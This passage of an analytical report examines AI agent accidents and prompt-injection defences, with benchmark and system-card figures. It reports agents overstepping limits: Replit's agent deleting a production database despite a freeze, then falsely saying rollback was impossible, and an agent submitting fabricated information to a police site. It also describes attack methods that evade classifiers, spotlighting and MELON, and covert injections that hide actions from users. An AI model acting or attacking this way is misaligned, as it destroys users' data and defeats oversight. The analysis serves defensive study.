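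The PocketOS deletion therefore seems to combine an unchecked assumption with overreach. Crane hasn't published the request he gave the agent, so a vague request may also have contributed. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, but in Crane's account it ran into an obstacle and chose a drastic way around it.

The model's ability may even have made the overreach worse. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and wrote a working request to Railway, which a weaker model might have failed to do. Agents also exceeded their authorised scope elsewhere in 2026 without any injection. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted fabricated information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during testing.

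### Replit and later deletions

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze when he had told it not to change anything.

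This is a clearer case of overreach than PocketOS because the agent violated an explicit ban. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which is no better evidence of the cause than the PocketOS confession. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

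Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. The separation would have helped in the PocketOS case too, provided the agent could not find a token for the production environment.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, made a different mistake in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post about it. The developer was reworking pages of a personal website and had connected the model directly to the site's live database. He had also allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

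The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma needs a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the live database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated files that lacked two of the tables, so those two disappeared. The lost data included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could recover most of it from backups and other sources.

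The error was closer to an unchecked assumption, or a gap in the model's knowledge of Prisma, than to overreach, because the developer had authorised the agent to work on that database. A person approving the command might also have missed the danger, since its stated purpose was a comparison and the request did not include the word "delete".

Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse. In this case, the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. That probably limited any further harm, but the data had already been deleted. The account comes from a single Reddit post, so it is better evidence that Opus 5 can make such an error than that it often does.

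Reports of accidental deletions can also assign the wrong cause. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an agent had deleted a finished season of the television show *The Challenge*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The production company still had the raw footage but no working backup of the edit, so it has to edit the season again. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

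### How reliably agents repeat a task

These incidents show how tool use can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. Benchmarks help estimate the failure rate by running an agent on the same tasks many times.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A second model played the customer. The agent had to follow a written policy while using tools to look up and change orders or bookings. Afterwards, a program compared the resulting database with the one a correct agent would have left.

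An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail the next time, so the researchers also measured how often it succeeded in every one of several runs. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of success on task i, their measure for k runs is:

pass^k = the average of p<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> over all tasks

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all eight of eight runs. This was a poor result for a business that might face the same request every day.

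The two figures also show that the agent was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them, since 0.61<sup>8</sup> is 0.019, but it did so on 25%. A developer who finds the unreliable tasks can give them to a person.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for phone customers to the test. In these tasks, the agent has to guide customers through steps they must take themselves, such as changing a setting on the phone. Scores had risen a great deal by February 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later deleted PocketOS's database, succeeded on about 92% of the shop tasks and 99% of the phone-support tasks.

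Those are averages for single runs, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 25%. They do imply that the model would succeed eight times out of eight on between about 51% and 92% of the shop tasks. The lower figure assumes that every task has the same 8% chance of failing on each run, and the higher one assumes that the same 8% of tasks account for all the failures.

A failed run isn't necessarily harmful. The agent may have wrongly refused a refund, which a colleague could correct later, or it may have cancelled the wrong order. The tests also give the agent a limited set of tools suited to the job, so it can score 99% without facing a situation like PocketOS's, where an agent hit an obstacle in one environment and, as a result, found a forgotten token for another.

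### One harmful call in 10,000

Even a very low error rate can lead to frequent accidents when agents make enough tool calls. Suppose that each call has a chance p of causing harm and that the calls are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The chance that n calls all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one harmful call is:

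1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one call in 10,000 is harmful, an agent that makes 20,000 calls has about an 86% chance of causing harm at least once, and would make two harmful calls on average. Twenty developers whose agents each make 50 calls a day would reach 20,000 calls in 20 working days. To reduce their chance of harm over that period to 1%, they would need a rate of about one harmful call in two million.

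The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. No benchmark provides a general value for p, partly because p depends on what the agent can access as well as on the model. PocketOS could have lowered its p by removing the token from that file, without changing models.

Real tool calls aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands which database is live may make several bad calls in a row, and every session that starts on the same computer can find the same token. Suppose harmful calls always come in groups of ten but still average two in every 20,000. The chance of at least one harmful call in 20,000 then falls from 86% to about 18%, but a company that has an accident has ten harmful calls instead of one or two.

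## Which cause appears most in incident records

Individual cases can't show which of the four causes does harm most often, because people mostly write up the striking ones. The largest attempt at a count is part of OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, published in early August. Wrong output that somebody believed or acted on ranks near the top of the list's incident data. Prompt injection is first on the list, but would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

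### How OWASP built the list

For earlier editions of OWASP's list, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to analyze the records, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort.

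The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes how the two sources compared for the risks that matter most here:

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incident data |
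|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

The incident data can't explain why prompt injection ranks first. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks, weighting the vote at 0.75 and the incident data at 0.25, injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk ranked second on both would have scored 2 and placed above it. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, in which case a large lead in the vote could have kept injection first. According to Invicti, OWASP also ranked injection first because it accepted an explanation for the missing incidents.

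### What the categories count

OWASP's categories don't match the four causes. Its prompt injection category covers both direct and indirect injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the misinformation category as false, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Causes of such output include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data.

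That definition covers hallucination and some model error, but also cases where a chatbot without tools misleads people. It may exclude cases like the PocketOS deletion, where the harmful output was a working request to a server rather than a false statement. The high count for misinformation is therefore good evidence that wrong output often causes harm, but much weaker evidence that wrong tool calls often do.

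Any of the four causes can be behind excessive agency. In a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury, who reconstructed the Cline attack, calls excessive agency the risk for which expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly. His company, Zenity, sells security for agents and supports the project. If he is right, a lot of damage happens where agents have more access than they need.

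This OWASP list also deals with the model only as a component of an application. The project leads say that once the model becomes an "actor" with tools and memory, the risk moves to a separate list for agents, which OWASP first published in December 2025. The two lists overlap, and the entry on excessive agency in this one refers readers to the agent list. But nobody can work out from these figures how many harmful tool calls each cause produced.

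### The defence effect

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the public count understates the danger of injection.

Invicti concludes that low incident counts mean "the defenses are working". There is some support for this, since GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the ordinary planted instructions that Choi and colleagues tried on it. But counts would also be low if hardly anyone had attempted an attack, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless somebody has also counted the attempts. Without that number, one could use the same argument to explain away a low count for any risk that practitioners fear.

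Sensitive information disclosure also fits the argument poorly, because data leaks are prominent in OWASP's data even though companies have spent heavily on preventing them for decades. OWASP could fairly reply that a leak is a result with many possible causes, and that privacy laws often require companies to report leaks.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are advancing faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with strong defences. He may think that something other than the model is stopping the attacks, such as limits on what an agent can access. But those limits would also reduce the harm from hallucinated or mistaken tool calls, so they don't easily explain why injection in particular is missing from the incident records.

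### Few attackers, or few reports

Perhaps few people are attempting prompt injection. The best evidence is Google's April 2026 study of public web pages, because it looked for planted instructions whether or not they had worked. It found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year. Separately, the security company Forcepoint has documented ten real-world payloads (planted texts meant for AI systems).

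Attackers exist, and they are becoming more active on the public web. It is unclear how common they are, since a 32% rise from a small number is still a small number, and ten examples can't establish a rate. Google's figure also leaves out email and private documents, the channels an attacker would use against an office assistant like Copilot. A malicious page has no effect until an agent reads it, so testing the defence effect would require knowing how many agents read those pages and what they did next.

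Under-reporting could also hide successful attacks. Someone who receives a false answer may well notice and complain in public, but the victim of an attack like EchoLeak might never learn of it. A company that discovers an injection may also prefer to fix it quietly, particularly if no law requires it to disclose the attack.

### What the databases contain, and how classifiers sort it

Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victims. A real theft can be missing from these databases if the attacker deceived an agent that a company built for its own staff, because there may be no product to issue an entry for.

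Misinformation is seldom a flaw in this sense, so most of the misinformation incidents probably came from the AI-harm database, whose contributors look for harm whether or not a patch exists. If so, the ranking depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each kind of database, and a different mix could have changed the order.

Sorting incidents is also difficult because one incident can fit several categories. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* ("overview") (2026) describes OWASP's diagram of its ten risks in concentric circles, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) classes prompt injection as an entry point, excessive agency as an amplifier, and misinformation and sensitive information disclosure as impacts.

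EchoLeak falls into all three circles. The injected email is the way in, the automatic loading of images is an amplifier, and the leak is the impact. OWASP now treats the image loading as improper output handling. The Cline compromise could be classed as prompt injection or excessive agency, but a record describing only the unauthorised release would belong under supply chain.

If the classifiers gave each record one label, they had to choose between how the attacker got in and what harm resulted. The harm is usually what the victim notices and what the record describes. How the attacker got in may take months to establish, and nobody has publicly confirmed it in the Cline case. Such labels would therefore tend to overcount impacts and undercount injection.

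OWASP dropped 1,075 incidents, about 14% of the total, because they had too little detail. The remaining 6,639 have one label each and are spread over ten or more categories, so the average category has at most 664. If companies are especially vague about how attackers got in, the dropped records could include enough injections to change the order of the categories.

### Data that would separate the explanations

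Several of these explanations may be true at once. Each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Company logs show many attempts, and more of them succeed where defences are weaker |
| Few attackers try | Attempts are rare even in the logs of undefended systems and decoys |
| Victims don't report attacks | Insurers' and investigators' confidential files contain a larger share of injections than public databases |
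| The databases collect other things | Injection ranks much higher in one kind of database than in the other |
| Classifiers label the result | Reviewers who label every step of a sample of incidents find injections filed under other risks |

OWASP could check the last two explanations with records it already has, by publishing a ranking for each database and having people reread a few hundred incidents. Together they probably account for a good part of the gap, since both would lower the injection count regardless of how active attackers were or how good the defences were. Defences may also have lowered the count, but these explanations make it unsafe to infer that from the count.

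The first three need information that companies keep to themselves, though a new European rule may release a little of it. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. If someone exploited another flaw like EchoLeak, the manufacturer would have to report it. But the rule covers products, not how a company deploys an agent, so it would not cover an attack that succeeded because the company had given its own agent too much access.

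### Accidents without an attacker

Counts of accidents have the opposite weakness because they leave out attacks. Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, has counted 188 cases in which no attacker was involved. This is consistent with misinformation's high ranking in OWASP's data, but it doesn't show what share of all incidents had no attacker. Measuring that share would require searching the same sources over the same period for attacks, using the same definition of an incident.

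Cyera also has a commercial interest in the result, as do many of the people who comment on OWASP's list. Constantin notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at a security company, Exabeam, and suggests reading his column about the list with both roles in mind. Cyera's interest is a reason to ask how it found its cases before treating 188 as an estimate of anything wider, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

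Accidents are also more likely to be recorded when the damage is obvious. The owner of a deleted database will notice and may well post about it, while a wrong figure that an agent enters in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed and never be recorded.

### Why frequency alone doesn't rank the causes

Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measures what has caused harm. The two can differ without either being wrong, because a practitioner may reasonably rank a rare risk first if a single incident could ruin a company.

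Many incidents of misinformation do little damage. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that hallucinates a security flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Suppose a company has 200 mishaps a year at an average cost of $500, and one injection attack that costs $300,000. The attack is one of 201 incidents but accounts for three quarters of the $400,000 total loss.

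Those numbers are invented, but there is a general reason to expect attacks to do more damage than accidents. Both can damage only what the agent can access. An accident destroys whatever the agent happened to be working on, which may be a draft or, as at PocketOS, the live database. An attacker can look for the most valuable thing the agent can access, choose a moment when nobody is watching, and reuse a successful message against every customer of the same product.

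Attackers don't always exploit that opportunity fully. The payload in the Cline release, for example, was fairly harmless. A small firm with little worth stealing may also be right to worry more about accidents, because they can happen even if no attacker targets it.

The past frequency of incidents is a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks. If a company keeps the same agents, tasks and permissions, last year's accidents give it a fair idea of this year's. Attackers respond to what they can gain, so a company that relaxes its defences against injection because it has seen few attacks may start to see more.

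## Defences that train the model or screen what it reads and proposes

Many defences against injection try to keep the model from obeying planted text, or to stop the resulting tool call before it runs. Developers can train the model to give untrusted text less authority, mark that text so the model can recognise it, screen it with a classifier, or compare each proposed tool call with the user's request. They designed these methods to stop attackers, but the methods might also stop a hallucinated package name or a wrong guess like the one at PocketOS, depending on what each one examines.

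### AgentDojo, the common test

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace where Choi and colleagues tried their data injections. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four separate environments, each with its own tools and made-up data:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
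| Slack (chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 attack cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to another account. The planted text is always in a place where a stranger could write and the agent will read.

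AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The first two measures are needed because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the mailbox or bank account before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

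AgentDojo's 2024 scores are out of date. The best models then completed fewer than 66% of its tasks, and GPT-4o followed the strongest single planted message in nearly half of the attack cases. More capable models were easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. By 2026, GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the benchmark's planted instructions.

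Debenedetti and colleagues warned that results from a fixed set of attacks would soon mislead people, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many researchers have kept using the original ones, so a low attack success rate may show only that a defence stops old attacks.

AgentDojo also captures some accidents, since an agent that books the wrong hotel when no attacker is present fails the task. But the utility score counts a wrong booking the same as an unfinished task, so it can't measure how often an agent's mistakes do harm.

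### Training a model to rank instructions by source

In the invoice example, an employee wanted a summary of a contract that contained a hidden order to delete a spreadsheet. To teach a model to ignore such orders, a developer ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above tool results. The developer then creates many training examples in which a low-ranked passage contains a command that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction, which makes it more likely to do so in similar situations.

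According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections, rewards it for recognising and refusing them, and adds classifiers as a second layer of defence.

Training needs no extra program while the agent runs, and a model may learn to resist attacks worded differently from its training examples. How far this resistance generalizes is uncertain, since GPT-5.2's did not extend to the forged data in Choi's tests.

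Ranking instructions doesn't prevent hallucination. When the assistant invented an archived copy of the spreadsheet, it was already following the highest-ranked request it had. Ranking also doesn't help with "clear out the 2025 invoices", because the problem was what the instruction meant. A model that follows its user's instructions more firmly might be less likely to break an explicit ban, such as the freeze that Replit's agent ignored, but AgentDojo doesn't test for that.

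### Marking untrusted text

Delimiters take less work because they change only the context. The application puts special markers around everything a tool returns, and the developer instructs the model to ignore any command between them. Microsoft researchers call their version spotlighting. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the model has just read it when it decides what to do next.

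David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts that marking makes injection harder, and one recent experiment supports him. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models equipped with a network engineer's tools, planting instructions in tickets, logs and alerts. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.50% of 240 trials. Spotlighting reduced this to 18.33%.

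Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found almost no benefit from delimiters when they tested them on four older models against an attack of their own. The attack's success rate barely changed on three of the models and rose from 32.5% to 37.1% on the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B.

Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks used. Half of those in NetInjectBench were blatant, such as orders to ignore policy, while Lee's attack was disguised as a follow-up message from the user. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about writing style and role tags.

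Delimiters don't help when the model invents a fact or misreads a request, because there is nothing for them to mark. Repeating the request may help a little with model error. AgentDojo found that several defences raised GPT-4o's utility when there was no attack, and suggests this was probably because they put more emphasis on the original instructions.

### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

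A classifier screens each tool result before the agent reads it. It is usually a much smaller model trained on a mixture of harmless text and known injections. It scores each passage, and if the score is above a threshold, the application withholds the passage or stops the agent. The main model needs no changes, so a company can add a classifier to an existing product.

The classifier's threshold is hard to set because injections are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails, one of which contains an injection, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. The classifier that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024 cut the attack success rate to about 8% but stopped so many harmless tasks that utility fell significantly.

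Some injections also look harmless on their own. A note saying that company policy requires someone to delete a file could be genuine, and so could the email that Aim Labs sent to Copilot. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in many ways. A trained classifier covers more wordings than a list of phrases, but it also depends on new attacks resembling old ones.

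This kind of classifier can't catch hallucination or model error, because it only checks text from outside. It would also have let through the files that spread react-codeshift, whose installation command looked like any other.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

A checker examines the actions a model proposes. Task Shield, one of the defences that Lee and colleagues tested, checks before each tool call whether the call serves the user's task, and blocks it if it doesn't. Deleting a spreadsheet doesn't serve a request to summarise a contract, so the checker can block the deletion without finding the hidden sentence that prompted it.

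This makes it the only one of the four methods with a real chance of stopping an accident, but the chance depends on the kind of accident. When the employee asked the assistant to delete files that had a copy in the archive, deleting the spreadsheet would have seemed to serve the request unless the checker looked in the archive and found no copy. The checker would also allow the agent to install a hallucinated package if the user had asked for a program that needed a package. The instruction "clear out the 2025 invoices" would be as ambiguous to the checker as it was to the agent.

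A checker that compares each request with the task is most likely to work against overreach. Deleting a disk is an unusual way to fix a login problem, so such a checker might have blocked the PocketOS agent's request. It might equally have allowed the deletion as a way to fix the problem, as the agent had proposed.

Planted text can mislead a judge model that reads it. Shayoni and colleagues tried a second model call as the judge, giving it the engineer's task and the proposed action but not the ticket or log. Unsafe actions fell to 10.00% of trials, compared with 18.33% for spotlighting. But such a judge may lack information it needs. If a user asks an agent to carry out the steps listed in an email, a judge that hasn't read the email can't check whether a proposed action is one of them.

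Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, took a different approach, which is to look for the passage that caused a suspicious call. ActGuard works in five steps:

1. Each time the agent proposes an action, it also predicts which tools it might reasonably use next.
2. Before the next action runs, ActGuard compares the chosen tool with the prediction. It doesn't forbid an unexpected tool, because plans change as the agent learns more, but it investigates.
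3. For an unexpected tool, it selects the five passages from earlier tool results that seem most relevant and removes each in turn, to see how strongly the choice of tool depends on that passage.
4. For an expected tool, it looks for the passages that the arguments may have come from, since an attacker could have changed only an address or a link.
5. Another model, the verifier, decides which of these passages are injections. ActGuard masks them, and the agent chooses its action again.

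The third step uses a score. Let f be the tool the agent chose and g the most likely of the expected tools. P is the probability a model gives to each tool with passage s in the context, and P′ is the probability without it. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score is:

Δ(s) = log [P(f) / P′(f)] − log [P(g) / P′(g)]

Suppose the model gives the delete tool a probability of 60% and the reading tool 30% when the contract includes the hidden sentence, and 1% and 90% when it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the sentence's score is log 60 − log (1/3), or about 5.2. A paragraph about payment terms that changed neither probability would score zero. ActGuard sends every passage with a score above zero to the verifier.

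If the verifier finds no injection, the action goes ahead. ActGuard would therefore let most accidents through, even if it had flagged the tool as unexpected. This rule is meant to avoid blocking an agent that has a good reason to change its plan, but ActGuard has no way to distinguish a good reason from a mistake.

In its designers' own tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, ActGuard lowered attack success about as far as the best existing defences while keeping utility close to its level without an attack. AgentDyn is the newer test, with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Some of its tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence that blocks all outside instructions does badly there. On AgentDojo, an earlier system called DRIFT did about as well as ActGuard.

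### Injections that the user never notices

Lee and colleagues divided successful injections into overt ones, where the agent's final answer mentions what it did for the attacker, and covert ones, where it doesn't. They made this distinction because a user who reads that an agent has changed a password can change it back.

They examined 2,087 successful attacks to find out what made the difference. In 70.92% of the overt cases, the agent finished right after the attacker's task. In 67.70% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task first. Lee and colleagues explain that the final answer tends to describe the last thing the agent did, so an attacker can hide an action by getting the agent to resume its work. They designed an attack to do this and ran it on 949 attack cases from a later version of AgentDojo. The figures in brackets are the covert successes:

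| Defence | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% (36.0%) | 32.5% (23.8%) | 38.5% (17.9%) | 47.8% (38.5%) |
| Delimiters | 56.3% (36.6%) | 37.1% (26.8%) | 36.3% (15.4%) | 47.8% (40.2%) |
| Classifier | 12.4% (7.6%) | 7.5% (5.2%) | 9.1% (6.0%) | 6.6% (4.6%) |
| Task Shield | 11.2% (10.8%) | 5.2% (4.1%) | 4.0% (3.0%) | 20.2% (17.9%) |

Attacks with similar success rates can differ greatly in danger. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older attack succeeded about as often as the new one when no defence was in place, but it was covert in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 23.8% for the new one.

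The classifier and Task Shield stopped most attacks. But on all four models, the attacks that got past Task Shield were more often covert than those that succeeded with no defence. On Qwen, the covert share rose from 65% to 96%. A company that uses a checker therefore can't count on its users to notice the attacks the checker misses.

All four models are now old. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the attack, and people checked some of its judgements. The explanation doesn't depend on an attacker, so an agent that makes a mistake halfway through a job but still finishes it may also leave the mistake out of its answer.

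### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Lee and colleagues used the same attack text against every defence, but a determined attacker would change the text until it worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took this approach in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They broke twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

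The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks that had little computing power and took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program with a great deal of computing power proposed a text and revised it based on the defended system's response. For each defence, they chose the kind of search they thought most likely to succeed. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

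Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
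| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests incoming text with a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences were against jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them in 96% to 100% of cases.

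Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the incoming text probably caused it. The automated search, at first by chance, found attacks that evade MELON by getting the agent to make the harmful call only in the first run.

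People did better than the programs. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. (These are counts, and a scenario fell if any one of several hundred people beat it, so the 100% says little about a lone attacker's chances.)

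The test was severe because, in attacks on classifiers, the program saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing a company would not. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They respond to the charge of unfairness by saying that security engineers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has enough computing power, and that a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware isn't secure.

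That is a fair standard for a claim of security, but a company may also want to know how many ordinary attackers a defence would stop, which the study can't show. It still describes classifiers as useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence.

They compare the failure of the trained models to earlier work on image recognition, where researchers found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Models became meaningfully resistant only when the researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack they had generated.

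Neither Task Shield nor ActGuard was among the twelve. ActGuard's designers included adaptive attacks in their own tests, but Task Shield's low rates in Lee's study come from attacks that were not tailored to it.

### Current attack success rates

AI companies now publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The figures depend heavily on what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on.

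Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat took these figures from its system card:

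| What the agent was doing | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a restricted setting | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The first and third rows are for the same model and the same number of attempts. A company that read only the coding result would badly misjudge the risk of letting the model operate a computer.

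OpenAI's figures are less detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat, and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content. In a comparison of developers' disclosures, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave a single score for the earlier GPT-5.5 against known attacks and didn't show how it changed with more attempts. VentureBeat also found no injection test in Google's model card for its Gemini 3 models.

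OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Uchibeke's payment test included two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it replayed attacks without adapting them.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated tool calls gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attackers' attempts are not independent, so the true figure may be much lower or higher.

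It is lower when some targets are harder than others. Suppose a model always fails one of 100 test scenarios and always passes the other 99. A single attack attempt per scenario succeeds 1% of the time on average, and 100 attempts per scenario still break only one scenario.

In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The model seems to have been very hard to beat in some scenarios, however often the attacker tried.

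When attackers learn from their failures, the chance is higher than the formula predicts. The programs and people in the study by Nasr and colleagues did this, and raised success rates on some defences from around 1% to above 95%.

Both calculations also assume that nobody stops the attacker partway. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises companies to log failed tool calls to spot the early attempts. If a company blocks the sender after the third suspicious email, the attacker never gets 100 tries. Logging and blocking work less well when the attacker can first practise on a copy of the agent, as Khan did with Cline's.

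### Whether the problem can be solved inside the model

David C doubts that engineers can ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Training, marking and detection all try, in his words, to "overlay a concept of 'instruction' and 'data'" on a technology that doesn't distinguish between them. These methods can make an attack less likely to work, but he advises companies to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

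Developers point to falling attack success rates. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agents against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With the model alone, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. New safeguards reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. Willison quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" after its release.

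Progress has been uneven. According to cozypet, a developer's blog, Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own tests when both ran without safeguards. If that is right, companies that upgraded to Opus 4.8 and used it without safeguards became easier to attack.

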